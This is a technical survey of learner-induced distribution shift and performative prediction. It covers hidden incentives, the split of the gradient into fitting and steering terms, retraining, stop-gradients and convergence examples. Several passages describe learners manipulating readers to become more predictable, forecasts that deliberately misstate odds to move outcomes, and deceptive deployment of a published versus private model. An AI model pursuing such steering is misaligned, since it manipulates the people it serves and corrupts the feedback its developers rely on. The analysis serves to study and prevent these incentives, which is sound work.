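# Myopic and Decoupled Training Objectives Against Distribution Shift That the Learner Causes

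## How a learning system changes its own data, and when it has an incentive to

A deployed machine learning system can change the data its developers later use to train and evaluate it. For example, a news recommender chooses which articles visitors see, and its developers score it on how accurately it predicts their clicks. The score rises if the recommender gets better at predicting its current visitors, but it also rises if visitors become easier to predict, because the unpredictable ones leave or the rest develop narrower tastes. Developers cannot tell from the accuracy score alone which of these happened.

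Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, coined the term auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) for a change in a learner's input data caused by the learner's own predictions or actions. In the news case, they regard a gain in accuracy from such a shift as a form of cheating, because the developers specified the goal of accurate prediction but not how to achieve it. Much of the theory of supervised learning, in which a program learns to predict labels from examples, excludes this problem by assuming that all examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. A recommender that keeps learning from visitors who have already seen its choices breaks that assumption.

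Both the mix of visitors and their interests can change. Let x be what the recommender knows about a visitor and y be what the visitor clicks. Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the mix of visitors. For example, an outlet that publishes inflammatory articles may attract readers with extreme views and lose moderate ones. Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), the interests of a given kind of visitor. Seeing a false story makes people rate it as more accurate, and presumably makes them more interested in such stories later. A developer who tracks only how each group of readers clicks would notice the change in interests but could miss a whole group leaving.

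Data also shift for reasons unrelated to the learner. A crash predictor trained on summer driving will encounter snowy roads in winter whether or not anyone acts on its predictions. ADS can also be a system's purpose. A working collision alarm makes its own predictions false because drivers brake, and its later data contain fewer crashes. Krueger and colleagues separate good shift from bad by asking what the designers wanted. The drop in crashes is good shift because the alarm was built to prevent them. A recommender that makes its readers more predictable causes bad shift if its designers wanted it to predict the interests readers already have. Applying this test requires a judgement about the system's purpose, which can't be replaced by measuring the size of the shift.

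### When an incentive is present, and when it matters

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour *present* to the extent that the behaviour would raise performance, such as accuracy or reward. A present incentive may have no effect on the learner. It is *hidden* if the learner would not learn the behaviour at above-chance levels even with unlimited capacity and training experience, and *revealed* if the learner would learn it given enough of both. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

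The recommender has an incentive to drive readers away whenever some types of reader are harder to predict than others. A training procedure that never connects today's recommendation with tomorrow's audience can hide this incentive. Running several recommenders side by side and copying the most accurate ones can reveal it again, as happened in the experiments of Krueger and colleagues. Even then, the learner may not pursue the incentive, because it has too little capacity or data, or because another way of raising the score works better. A developer who sees no sign of manipulation therefore has only weak evidence that the incentive is hidden, since the learner may merely not have found it yet.

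Machine learning developers commonly hide incentives from the learner. For example, a model would score higher on a test set if it fitted that set's accidental features, so developers keep the test set away from the learner. The incentive still exists, but the learner cannot respond to it unless someone changes the procedure in a way that exposes information about the test set.

Another line of work infers an agent's incentives from a causal graph. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) represents a decision problem as a graph whose nodes are the agent's decision, the variables in its environment and its utility, with arrows for causal influence. It uses the graph to identify which nodes the agent can have an incentive to observe and which it can have an incentive to control. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control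 and Impact* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) argues that the earlier definitions overstated the incentives that shape an agent's behaviour, and narrows control incentives to what the agent has reason to control *with its decision*. An agent has a control incentive over a variable in this sense only if its decision can affect the variable and it gains utility through that effect, which requires a directed path in the graph from the decision through the variable to the utility.

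For the recommender, the path runs from the article shown, through the reader's interests, to the accuracy of later predictions. The graph can only be as good as the causal knowledge used to draw it. *Agent Incentives* (2021), a later paper in the same line of work, illustrates this with two diagrams of one situation. If a variable affects the utility but the diagram omits that arrow, the diagram shows no control incentive where one exists. A developer who draws readers' interests as fixed, with no arrow from the articles shown, makes this kind of mistake.

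A diagram shows which incentives an objective creates in an environment, but not whether a given training algorithm would discover them. Krueger and colleagues present their work as filling that gap. Their vocabulary of hidden incentives can also seem to conflict with the diagrams. Suppose the developers train the recommender only on the accuracy of its current prediction. A diagram with that score as the utility has no path through future readers, so it shows no incentive to change them. Krueger and colleagues would still call the incentive present and hidden, because changing the readers would raise accuracy over time. Their usage has a practical advantage because the developers usually look at accuracy over time when they decide which version to keep.

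A designer can remove a recommender's incentive to change its readers' interests, forbid it to change them, or reward it for keeping them constant. With the incentive removed, the recommender may still change interests incidentally, and readers may still change their minds because an article contained a good argument. A prohibition would have to rule out these effects too. A reward for constant interests would create what the diagrams call a control incentive over the reader's interests, giving the recommender a reason to withhold anything that might persuade a reader. Krueger and colleagues often prefer removing the incentive for this reason. They also doubt that designers could write a reward that weighs every possible side effect correctly. Learning the reward from human feedback does not solve this problem, because the system can earn better feedback by changing the people who give it.

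### The distribution map, the stable point and the optimum

Researchers in performative prediction study how to predict well despite the same feedback. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as "I promise", does something by being said. In the leading example from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

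Their central device is the distribution map, written D(θ). Here θ stands for the parameters of a model, the numbers that fix its predictions, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying that model. A data point Z consists of features and an outcome, so the map covers changes in who arrives as well as changes in what they do. With a loss ℓ(Z; θ) that measures the error of model θ on the point Z, the performative risk is

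PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

This is the expected loss of a model on the data that its own deployment produces. The parameters affect this loss through both the predictions and the data, and whoever deploys the model usually does not know the map D.

Two kinds of model could reasonably be called the solution. To define them, Perdomo and colleagues separate the two roles of θ and write DPR(θ, θ′) for the loss of model θ′ on the data that model θ induces.

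- A model θ is *performatively stable* if DPR(θ, θ) ≤ DPR(θ, θ′) for every θ′. No other model fits the data it induces any better, and retraining on those data has no reason to change it.
- A model θ is a *performative optimum* if DPR(θ, θ) ≤ DPR(θ′, θ′) for every θ′. It has the lowest performative risk of all models, each one judged on its own data.

Neither property implies the other. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) points out that stability is also much easier to check, because one can deploy the model, collect data, fit a new model, and see whether it does any better. In general, the same data provide no information about how a different model would perform after its own deployment. The paper compares stable points to echo chambers, in which people hear nothing that challenges what they already believe.

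Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the coin's bias without the prediction's influence and ε is how strongly the prediction affects the coin. Under squared error, the stable model is θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimum is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2 and X = +1, the coin would land heads 70% of the time without the prediction's influence. The two models give the following values in this case.

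| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads | Actual chance once deployed | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted as if there were no feedback | 0.200 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable point | 0.250 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimum | 0.333 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimum has the lowest loss of the three models, even though its stated probability has the largest error. Exaggerating the probability adds some loss through the error, but it also pushes the coin further from even odds, which makes the coin easier to predict and reduces the loss by more. The stable model states the true probability, but it has also moved that probability, from 70% to 75%.

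The gap between these solutions is a separate problem for a forecaster whose audience wants honest probabilities. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies scoring rules that reward an expert for reporting true beliefs when the report has no influence on events. It shows that when the report does have influence, the one with the highest expected score generally does not match what the expert believes will happen after making it. Reports that do match can differ widely. In the paper's example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Given how readers are assumed to respond, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate, even though they leave the bank with very different risks of a run.

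Under the basic distribution map, deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same data. This is a strong simplification for a recommender, because a year of exposure changes its readers. Some later work drops it, and Kehrenberg and colleagues review versions in which the data also depend on earlier deployments. Work on hidden incentives depends on distinguishing the reward an action brings now from the reward it brings later by changing the audience, and the simplification removes this distinction. Performative risk measures the loss after the shift has taken place and does not account for the order of events.

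### Two literatures with different aims

The problem is older than machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an economic forecast published with authority would alter the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true. If the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, at least one forecast equals the outcome it brings about. The stable point is a later form of this idea. Researchers in statistics and machine learning took little notice of the problem until Perdomo and colleagues published their framework in 2020.

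The work on hidden incentives appeared in the same year and came out of AI safety research, drawing on the previous year's causal influence diagrams and older worries about systems that acquire reasons to influence the world. The aim is to control what the learner is rewarded for, even if that means giving up accuracy gained by manipulating people. Perdomo and colleagues want models that are accurate under feedback, and they describe retraining, which practitioners had seen as a nuisance, as a natural movement towards equilibrium. The two approaches differ in emphasis. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner connect the ability to move people through predictions with the market power of digital platforms. Kehrenberg and colleagues advise against modelling voters' reactions to sharpen an election forecast. They want the forecast to be simple enough to audit and free of attempts at manipulation.

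The founding papers do not cite each other, which is unsurprising given their dates. But the later surveys, by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner and by Kehrenberg and colleagues, cite neither the paper on hidden incentives nor the work on causal influence diagrams. The 2026 survey does cite Oesterheld and colleagues, who take their formal setting from Perdomo and colleagues and their motivation from proposals for a safe "oracle" AI that only answers questions. That citation gives the literatures some connection, but the surveys do not include the distinction between hidden and revealed incentives.

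### What to ask of a method

Both literatures offer methods to counter distribution shift that the learner causes, but a method can meet one literature's standard and fail the other's. Four questions distinguish the two standards.

If a method leaves in place any training signal that rewards shifting the data, including in how developers choose between models, it at best hides the incentive to shift it.

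The fact that the dynamics settle doesn't show that the outcome is good, since the bank-run forecast can settle at 90% as well as at 10%.

A model can shift its data even when it has no incentive to. The stable coin model, for example, gains nothing from misstating the odds but still shifts them by five percentage points.

Some methods assume a known distribution map, some assume an environment without memory, and some assume access to copies of an environment that do not affect one another. A deployed recommender may satisfy none of these assumptions.

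## Two ways to lower the loss: predict better or make the data easier

A model's parameters affect both its predictions and the data, so it can reach a low performative risk in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. For example, a platform can learn what its customers like, or it can steer their consumption towards a pattern that better suits its objective. The derivative of the risk has a separate term for each, and the steering term is the part of the training signal that rewards shifting the data.

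### The gradient as a sum

Write p(z; θ) for the density of D(θ), which measures how common the data point z is after the deployment of model θ. Performative risk multiplies the loss on each point by how common that point is, and adds up the results:

PR(θ) = ∫ ℓ(z; θ) p(z; θ) dz.

A small change in θ alters both factors under the integral, so the product rule for derivatives gives two terms. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, which is the list of derivatives with respect to each parameter in turn:

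∇PR(θ) = ∫ ∇ℓ(z; θ) p(z; θ) dz + ∫ ℓ(z; θ) ∇p(z; θ) dz.

The first integral is already an average over the data. To turn the second into an average as well, note that the derivative of log p is ∇p divided by p, so p ∇log p can replace ∇p. The result is

∇PR(θ) = E[∇ℓ(Z; θ)] + E[ℓ(Z; θ) ∇log p(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) splits the gradient in this way, and *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues, 2026) applies the same split to a wider range of losses and data. The first term is the *fitting term* and the second the *steering term*.

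The fitting term is the gradient of ordinary supervised learning. It holds the data fixed and averages how the loss on each point would change if the model changed. A negative value means that raising θ would lower the loss with the data fixed, so gradient descent on this term raises θ.

The steering term multiplies the loss ℓ, which measures how badly the model does on a point, by ∇log p, the proportional rate at which that point becomes more common as θ rises. If ∇log p equals 2, raising θ by 0.01 makes such points about 2% more common. The steering term is negative when raising θ makes hard points rarer and easy ones more common. Suppose half of a recommender's readers are predictable, with a loss of 0.1, and half are erratic, with a loss of 0.3, so the average loss is 0.2. If a small change in θ makes the predictable readers 2% more common and the erratic ones 2% less common, the average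 falls to 0.198, although no prediction has improved.

Probabilities always sum to one, so the proportional changes average to zero over the data. Hamaguchi and colleagues show that subtracting the average loss from ℓ therefore leaves the steering term unchanged. The term depends only on differences in loss between points, so it is zero for a model with the same loss on every point, however strongly the model's deployment moves the data.

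Developers can estimate the fitting term from one batch of data, but not the steering term, which depends on how the data would change if the model were slightly different.

The steering term has a second form for cases where deployment changes each person's data rather than the mix of people. Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, model this with a function φ that turns a person's original data z₀ into z = φ(z₀, θ). The steering term is then the average of ∂ℓ/∂z times ∂φ/∂θ, where ∂ℓ/∂z measures how much the loss changes as the person's data change, and ∂φ/∂θ measures how much the data change as θ changes.

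### One derivative for each argument

The decoupled performative risk DPR(θ, θ′) gives each role of the parameters its own argument. The fitting term is its derivative in the second argument, the model under evaluation. The steering term is its derivative in the first, the model that shapes the data. In both cases one takes the derivative first and then sets θ′ equal to θ. Since PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ), changing θ in the performative risk moves both arguments at once and the two derivatives add up. (Izzo and colleagues write the arguments in the opposite order, so the term they number first is the fitting term.)

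When the risk is smooth and neither solution lies at the edge of the permitted range, the fitting term is zero at a stable point, and the fitting and steering terms sum to zero at an optimum. If the steering term at an optimum is nonzero, the fitting term is also nonzero, so some other model would fit the optimum's own data better than the optimum does.

### The biased coin in full

In the coin example of Perdomo and colleagues, μ is the coin's own bias and ε is how strongly the forecast influences the coin. We can take X = +1, since X = −1 is its mirror image and has the same loss.

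Let q be the true chance of heads. Under squared error, the expected loss of a forecast is q(1 − q) plus the squared difference between the forecast and q. The first part is the coin's variance, which is largest at even odds and which no forecast can remove. If model θ shapes the coin and model θ′ makes the forecast, then q = ½ + μ + εθ and the forecast is ½ + θ′. Expanding the squares gives

DPR(θ, θ′) = ¼ − 2μθ′ − 2εθθ′ + θ′².

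At θ′ = θ, its derivative in θ′ is the fitting term, 2(1 − ε)θ − 2μ, and its derivative in θ is the steering term, −2εθ. The fitting term is zero at the stable point, μ/(1 − ε), and the two terms sum to zero at the optimum, μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = ε = 0.2, the fitting term is 1.6θ − 0.4 and the steering term is −0.4θ.

| θ | Forecast | True chance | Coin's variance | Squared error of forecast | Performative risk | Fitting term | Steering term |
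|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.200 (feedback ignored) | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.1924 | 0.0016 | 0.1940 | −0.080 | −0.080 |
| 0.250 (stable point) | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0 | −0.100 |
| 0.333 (optimum) | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1789 | 0.0044 | 0.1833 | +0.133 | −0.133 |

At θ = 0.2 both terms are negative, so a learner that follows only the fitting term raises θ and makes the coin more lopsided, as does a learner that follows both terms. Someone who saw only this part of training could not tell whether the steering term affected it.

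At the stable point, the forecast of 75% is exactly right, but the steering term is not zero. The loss is 0.0625 for heads and 0.5625 for tails. Raising θ changes the probability of heads at a proportional rate of 0.2/0.75, or about 0.267, and that of tails at −0.2/0.25, or −0.8. Multiplying each outcome's loss by its probability and proportional rate of change, then adding the results, gives a steering term of 0.75 × 0.0625 × 0.267 − 0.25 × 0.5625 × 0.8 = −0.1. Raising θ would therefore still lower the loss by making tails rarer.

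Because of this, the forecast that minimizes the loss misstates the odds. If the coin stayed at 75%, exaggerating the forecast to 83.3% would raise the loss from 0.1875 to 0.1944. But the coin shifts in response to the forecast, which lowers the loss to 0.1833.

The cost of the error limits the exaggeration, because one number has to serve both as the forecast and as the influence on the coin. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues study what happens when an institution escapes this constraint by showing people one model and using another. In their version of the coin, loan applicants respond to a published score while the lender relies on a private one. With the numbers used here, a lender could publish a 100% chance of repayment, which would raise the true chance to 80%, and then privately forecast 80%. Its loss would be 0.16, well below the ordinary optimum. (The paper also permits published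 scores above 100%, which lower the loss further.)

### How general the result is

The conflict between accuracy and score extends beyond the coin example. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) considers forecasts of a yes-or-no event that the forecast itself influences. A strictly proper scoring rule makes honesty the unique best policy when forecasts have no influence. When forecasts do have influence, the honest report is not even a local maximum of the expected score under any such rule, unless the probability is exactly one half. Adding a penalty for detected misreports does not restore honesty. The exception at one half is consistent with the gradient, since both outcomes then earn the same score and the forecaster gains nothing by making either more likely.

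Oesterheld and colleagues extend the point to any number of outcomes. A best-scoring report is honest only if the forecast's influence and the scoring rule's slope cancel exactly. If the influence is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, this almost never happens for reports that give every outcome some chance. They also show that under the quadratic scoring rule, which is equivalent to squared error, the best-scoring forecast misses the truth by at most the strength of its influence times its distance from even odds. The best-scoring forecast for the coin reaches this bound, overstating the chance of heads by 6.7 percentage points (0.2 times 33.3).

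A different scoring rule can reduce the error, within limits. Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that keep the error below any chosen level when there are two outcomes and the forecast's influence is bounded. But any such rule must make accuracy vastly more important at some probabilities than at others, which would make it hard to use for training a model or paying an expert. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

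The steering term is not in itself a sign of manipulation. Hamaguchi and colleagues give the example of a seller who sets profit margins and whose loss is the negative of profit. If sales stayed fixed, a higher margin would always increase profit, so a seller who followed only the fitting term would keep raising prices for as long as anything sold. The steering term accounts for the fall in sales that higher prices cause, so a seller who ignores it sets prices too high.

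Ignoring the steering term can lead to the worst possible model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a problem in which the only stable point maximises performative risk. In one version, every data point lies at z = 0.75θ and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. The fitting term is 0.25θ, so a learner that follows it alone moves towards θ = 0. The steering term is −0.75θ, which is three times as large and would move the learner away from zero. Performative risk is −0.25θ², which is highest at θ = 0, where the learner that ignores steering stops. Whether developers should keep the steering term therefore depends on whether they want the learner to influence the data, as the seller does and a forecaster's audience usually does not.

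### The test and its limits

The methods in the following sections can be compared by what they do to the steering term of the gradient. For example, repeated retraining and stopped gradients drop it, while methods that minimise performative risk have to estimate it. Dropping the term removes the reward for moving the data within an update, but the data still move whenever a step along the fitting term changes θ.

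The test applies to only one update at a time. Even if no update has a steering term, an outer procedure can still favour learners whose data became easier. One such procedure is copying accurate recommenders, as in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

The gradient also does not describe what a trained model aims at. Oesterheld and colleagues mostly analyse a highly capable expert that has its own beliefs about how its forecast will affect events and picks the report with the highest expected score. Such an expert would take its influence into account regardless of which updates produced it. They treat the case where developers sample outcomes to train a model as a separate interpretation of the same mathematics, in which the task is to design a training procedure with the right incentives. We cannot tell from the gradient formula whether training on the fitting term alone could produce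 an expert that takes its influence into account, because that depends on how models generalise.

Influence can also take a route that the steering term misses. Suppose a recommender chooses how sensational today's article is, a number a₁, and makes another choice a₂ tomorrow. The reader's interests tomorrow, s, depend on a₁. The total loss over the two days is

ℓ₁(a₁) + ℓ₂(a₂, s(a₁)),

and its derivative with respect to a₁ is ℓ₁′(a₁) + (∂ℓ₂/∂s) s′(a₁). The last product rewards changing the reader. It has the same structure as the second form of the steering term, but it enters through tomorrow's loss, and today's data need not have moved at all. The basic distribution map cannot represent this delay. Perdomo and colleagues note that any performative prediction problem can be restated as one of reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards over a sequence of actions, although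 the restatement loses much of the structure that makes their problem tractable. For a system that acts in sequence, one must therefore also check whether training credits an action with the rewards that arrive after it.

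## Repeated retraining and stopped gradients

Developers usually respond to distribution shift by retraining the model on fresh data. Perdomo and colleagues analyse two versions of this procedure, and neither computes the steering term.

In *repeated risk minimisation*, developers deploy the model θₜ, collect data from D(θₜ), and find the model with the lowest average loss on those data. They deploy that model next and start again:

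θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ).

The minimisation varies only the model under evaluation. The data stay those of θₜ, although deploying the new model will replace them.

*Repeated gradient descent* takes one step per deployment instead of finding the best fit:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η E[∇ℓ(Z; θₜ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ).

Here η is the step size, and if a step would leave the permitted range, the procedure moves to the nearest permitted model instead. The average in the formula is the fitting term, so the procedure is gradient descent on performative risk without the steering term.

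Suppose a video app predicts that a person will watch θ hours next week and queues that many hours of video. The person then watches 1 + εθ hours, so ε measures how strongly the queue influences them, and the loss is the squared error of the prediction. Repeated risk minimisation sets each prediction to the hours last observed. With ε = 0.5 and a first prediction of zero, the predictions are 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75 hours and approach 2, where the prediction is correct. Repeated gradient descent with η = 0.25 gives 0, 0.5, 0.875 and 1.156 hours and approaches the same value more slowly.

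### Cutting the gradient on purpose

The training program receives data from a real deployment as recorded numbers. It has no formula that connects them to θ, so it cannot differentiate through them, and the steering term is missing even though no one removed it.

This changes when developers have a differentiable simulator of their users. Kehrenberg and colleagues distinguish expensive samples from real deployments and cheap samples from simulation, and they consider repeated risk minimisation practical mainly with cheap ones. But a simulator also gives the program the missing formula. For the video app, it would compute the hours watched, z = 1 + εθ, and then the loss (z − θ)². Standard software differentiates a program by applying the chain rule backwards through every operation, and here it would return

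2(θ − z) + 2ε(z − θ).

The first part is the fitting term and the second is the steering term. Developers remove the steering term by applying a stop-gradient to z, which leaves its value unchanged in the loss but sets its derivative to zero in the gradient computation. The gradient is then 2(θ − z), which gives the same update as recorded data would.

Developers have to stop the gradient along every route from the model to the data. If a simulated reader's choices depend on both interests and mood, and the developers stop the gradient only through interests, part of the steering term remains. In a simulation that spans several days, they also have to stop the gradient through the variables that carry the reader's state from one day to the next. They can also bring the steering term back without differentiating the simulator, for example by running slightly different models, each on its own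 simulated data, and moving towards the one with the lowest loss.

### When retraining settles

The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues has three conditions, each with a constant.

- The loss is γ-strongly convex in θ. It curves upwards at least as much as the parabola γθ²/2, so every dataset has a single best model.
- The loss is β-smooth. Its gradient ∇ℓ(z; θ) changes by at most β times any change in z or in θ.
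- The distribution map is ε-sensitive. If two models are a distance d apart, their data are at most εd apart. The distance between two distributions is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.

If ε is below γ/β, there is exactly one stable point, and repeated risk minimisation converges to it from any starting model.

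To see why, take two models a distance d apart and retrain each on its own data. The two datasets differ by at most εd, so by smoothness the average gradient at any fixed model differs between them by at most βεd. The second retrained model has zero average gradient on the second dataset (assuming it lies inside the permitted range), so its average gradient on the first dataset is at most βεd. Because the curvature is at least γ, it lies within βεd/γ of the first retrained model, which is the best fit to the first dataset. The retrained models are therefore at most εβ/γ times as far apart as the original ones. If one of the original models is the stable point, retraining leaves it in place, and the other's distance from it shrinks to at most εβ/γ times its previous value in every round.

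The factor εβ/γ determines how many rounds this takes. Cutting the distance to 1% of its starting value takes up to 7 rounds if the factor is 0.5, 44 if it is 0.9 and 459 if it is 0.99. Every round requires a deployment and enough time for people to respond. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that traffic may settle within hours of a change in route recommendations, whereas loan applicants may take years to adapt to a new credit model.

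For repeated gradient descent, Perdomo and colleagues proved convergence only under a stricter condition, which approaches ε < γ/(β + γ) as the steps become small. In the video app, this lowers the threshold from 1 to 0.5. They left open whether the two procedures actually differ in when they converge. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites later proofs that stochastic gradient descent, which updates on one sampled data point at a time, converges over the whole range below γ/β.

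Meeting these thresholds guarantees convergence, but a particular problem may converge without meeting them. Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants who alter three of their ten recorded features in response to a credit model. Repeated gradient descent converged when the applicants responded weakly, even though none of the tested strengths met its theoretical condition, and diverged when they responded strongly. The 18,357 loan records were real, but a formula generated the applicants' reactions, so the experiment tests the mathematics rather than how borrowers behave.

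### What happens when a condition fails

In the worst case, however, repeated risk minimisation needs all the conditions to converge. For each condition, Perdomo and colleagues construct an example in which that condition fails and the procedure never converges.

| What fails | Loss | Outcome after deploying θ | Result of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data respond with a jump | (y − θ)², θ between 0 and 1 | 1 if θ is below ½, otherwise 0 | Alternates between 0 and 1 |
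| The loss is not strongly convex | βyθ, θ between −1 and 1 | εθ | Alternates between −1 and 1 |
| The loss is not smooth | A steep loss with a kink | εθ | Alternates between 2 and −1/(2ε) |
| ε is at least γ/β | (y − θ)² | 1 + εθ | Rises without end if ε = 1, moves away ever faster if ε > 1 |

With the linear loss in the second row, any positive outcome makes −1 the best model and any negative outcome makes 1 the best. Even a very weak response therefore makes the model switch between −1 and 1.

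Jumps occur wherever an institution acts on a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo mention schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. They cite Wisconsin data in which the actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff. A small change in the model can move a student across it, so no finite ε describes the response.

With two or more parameters, retraining can also cycle. Let the data lie at Aθ, where A turns a vector by 90 degrees and multiplies its length by ρ, and let the loss be half the squared distance between the data and θ. Then γ = β = 1 and ε = ρ. Each round of repeated risk minimisation replaces θ with Aθ. If ρ = 1, the model moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and back to (1, 0). It spirals inwards if ρ is below 1 and outwards if ρ is above 1.

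Smaller steps help here by correcting the overshooting. The fitting term is θ − Aθ, and repeated gradient descent converges to zero for any ρ, provided η is below 2/(1 + ρ²). Smaller steps do not help the video app when ε is above 1, because each step toward the observed hours then raises those hours by more than the step.

The rotation also shows that stopped-gradient updates need not be steepest descent on any fixed objective, because no function of θ has θ − Aθ as its gradient. A learner that followed the full gradient of performative risk, (1 + ρ²)θ, would move straight towards zero.

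### Settling at the worst model

The counterexample from Miller and colleagues, in which the only stable point has the highest performative risk, meets every condition of the convergence theorem. With data at z = 0.75θ and a loss of θ²/2 − θz, both β and γ are 1 and ε is 0.75. On fixed data, the best model is θ = z, so every round multiplies θ by 0.75. The table starts from θ = 1. (The losses are negative, and a lower number is better.)

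| Round | Model deployed | Its loss on its own data | Loss of the retrained model on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | −0.250 | −0.281 |
| 1 | 0.750 | −0.141 | −0.158 |
| 2 | 0.563 | −0.079 | −0.089 |
| 3 | 0.422 | −0.044 | −0.050 |

In every round, retraining lowers the loss on the current data, for example from −0.250 to −0.281. Deployment then changes the data, and the loss rises to −0.141. A developer who tests each new model on the latest batch would record an improvement every time, while the loss after deployment rose steadily to zero, the maximum of the performative risk −0.25θ².

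In this problem, retraining converges to the point that maximises the risk whenever ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β. If θ may range from −R to R, the stable point's loss exceeds the optimum's by 0.25R², which grows without bound as R increases.

This is consistent with a second theorem of Perdomo and colleagues, which bounds the distance between any stable point and any optimum by 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. In this problem L equals R, so the theorem allows a distance of 1.5R, while the actual distance is R. The bound is uninformative here, but it becomes informative when the loss depends only weakly on the data.

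"Worst" here refers to the loss. Suppose z is a reader's interest in a subject, with zero as its value before any deployment. Retraining then returns the interest to zero, while the optimum pushes it as far as the permitted range allows. Someone who wants the recommender not to change readers' interests would therefore prefer the stable point.

### When several predictions confirm themselves

There is only one stable point below the threshold γ/β, but there may be several above it, and their consequences can differ greatly. In the bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove accurate.

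Which stable forecast retraining reaches depends on how depositors respond. Suppose the chance of a run is 10% when the forecast is 10%, 40% when it is 50%, 80% when it is 70% and 90% when it is 90%, and is linear between these points. Under squared error, each new forecast equals the chance of a run that the last one produced. Starting from 55%, the forecasts are 50%, 40% and 32.5%, and they approach 10%, while starting from 65%, they are 70%, 80% and 85%, and they approach 90%. The stable forecast of 60% lasts only if retraining starts exactly there, because the depositors' response doubles any small departure from it.

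The first forecast therefore determines whether the bank is likely to fail. Neither retraining nor a stopped gradient favours the harmless outcome, since the fitting term is zero at all three stable forecasts. The expected squared error of a correct forecast is also the same at both extremes, 0.09 at 10% and at 90%. Someone who wants the bank to survive has to choose a starting forecast that makes survival likely, or add a preference between the outcomes to the objective.

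### Neural networks, memory and sequences of actions

The convergence theorem does not cover neural networks, because their loss is not convex in their parameters. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) avoid this problem by modeling the data as depending on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. Squared error is strongly convex in the prediction, even when a complicated network produces it.

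In exchange, they need a stronger condition on the data. They measure shift by the χ² divergence, which compares how common each data point is under two models and is infinite if one model's data include a kind of point that never appears in the other's. Deployment may therefore make some kinds of people rarer or more common, but no model may produce a kind that would never appear under another. They show by example that if shift is measured by the earth mover's distance instead, retraining can alternate between two models forever, however small ε is.

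Under the theorem's conditions, repeated risk minimisation converges to a single stable set of predictions if a mixture of any two permitted prediction functions is also permitted. Neural networks of a fixed size generally lack this property. For them, the theorem guarantees only that retraining with squared error ends near a stable predictor. How near depends on how well the networks can approximate the best predictor.

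Mofakhami and colleagues tested this on credit data with a small two-layer network. In their simulation, a lender rejects an applicant with a probability equal to the predicted risk plus a constant δ, and a rejected applicant swaps some easily changed features for another person's. Retraining converged at δ = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, consistent with the theory. But the guarantee for networks requires δ above about 0.67, so the lender must reject every applicant at least two thirds of the time. Any two models must then treat applicants similarly, so the data change little from one model to the other. The theorem also assumes that developers find the best network in each round, whereas the experiment approximated it by gradient descent.

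The basic distribution map also omits memory, which is a feature of real deployments. As Kehrenberg and colleagues describe, Gavin Brown, Shlomi Hod and Iden Kalemaj replaced the map with a transition map, which computes the next distribution from both the deployed model and the current distribution. A model and a distribution are then stable as a pair if the distribution no longer changes while the model stays deployed and the model is the best fit to that distribution.

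In one version of this setting, a fraction α of the data in each round reflects the new model and the rest carries over from the previous round. If α is 0.1, about 35% of the original distribution remains after ten rounds with the same model, so a developer who measures the shift early will underestimate it. The data can settle only at D(θ), as they would without memory. In other settings, past exposure may leave permanent effects, and where the data settle can then depend on which models people encountered earlier.

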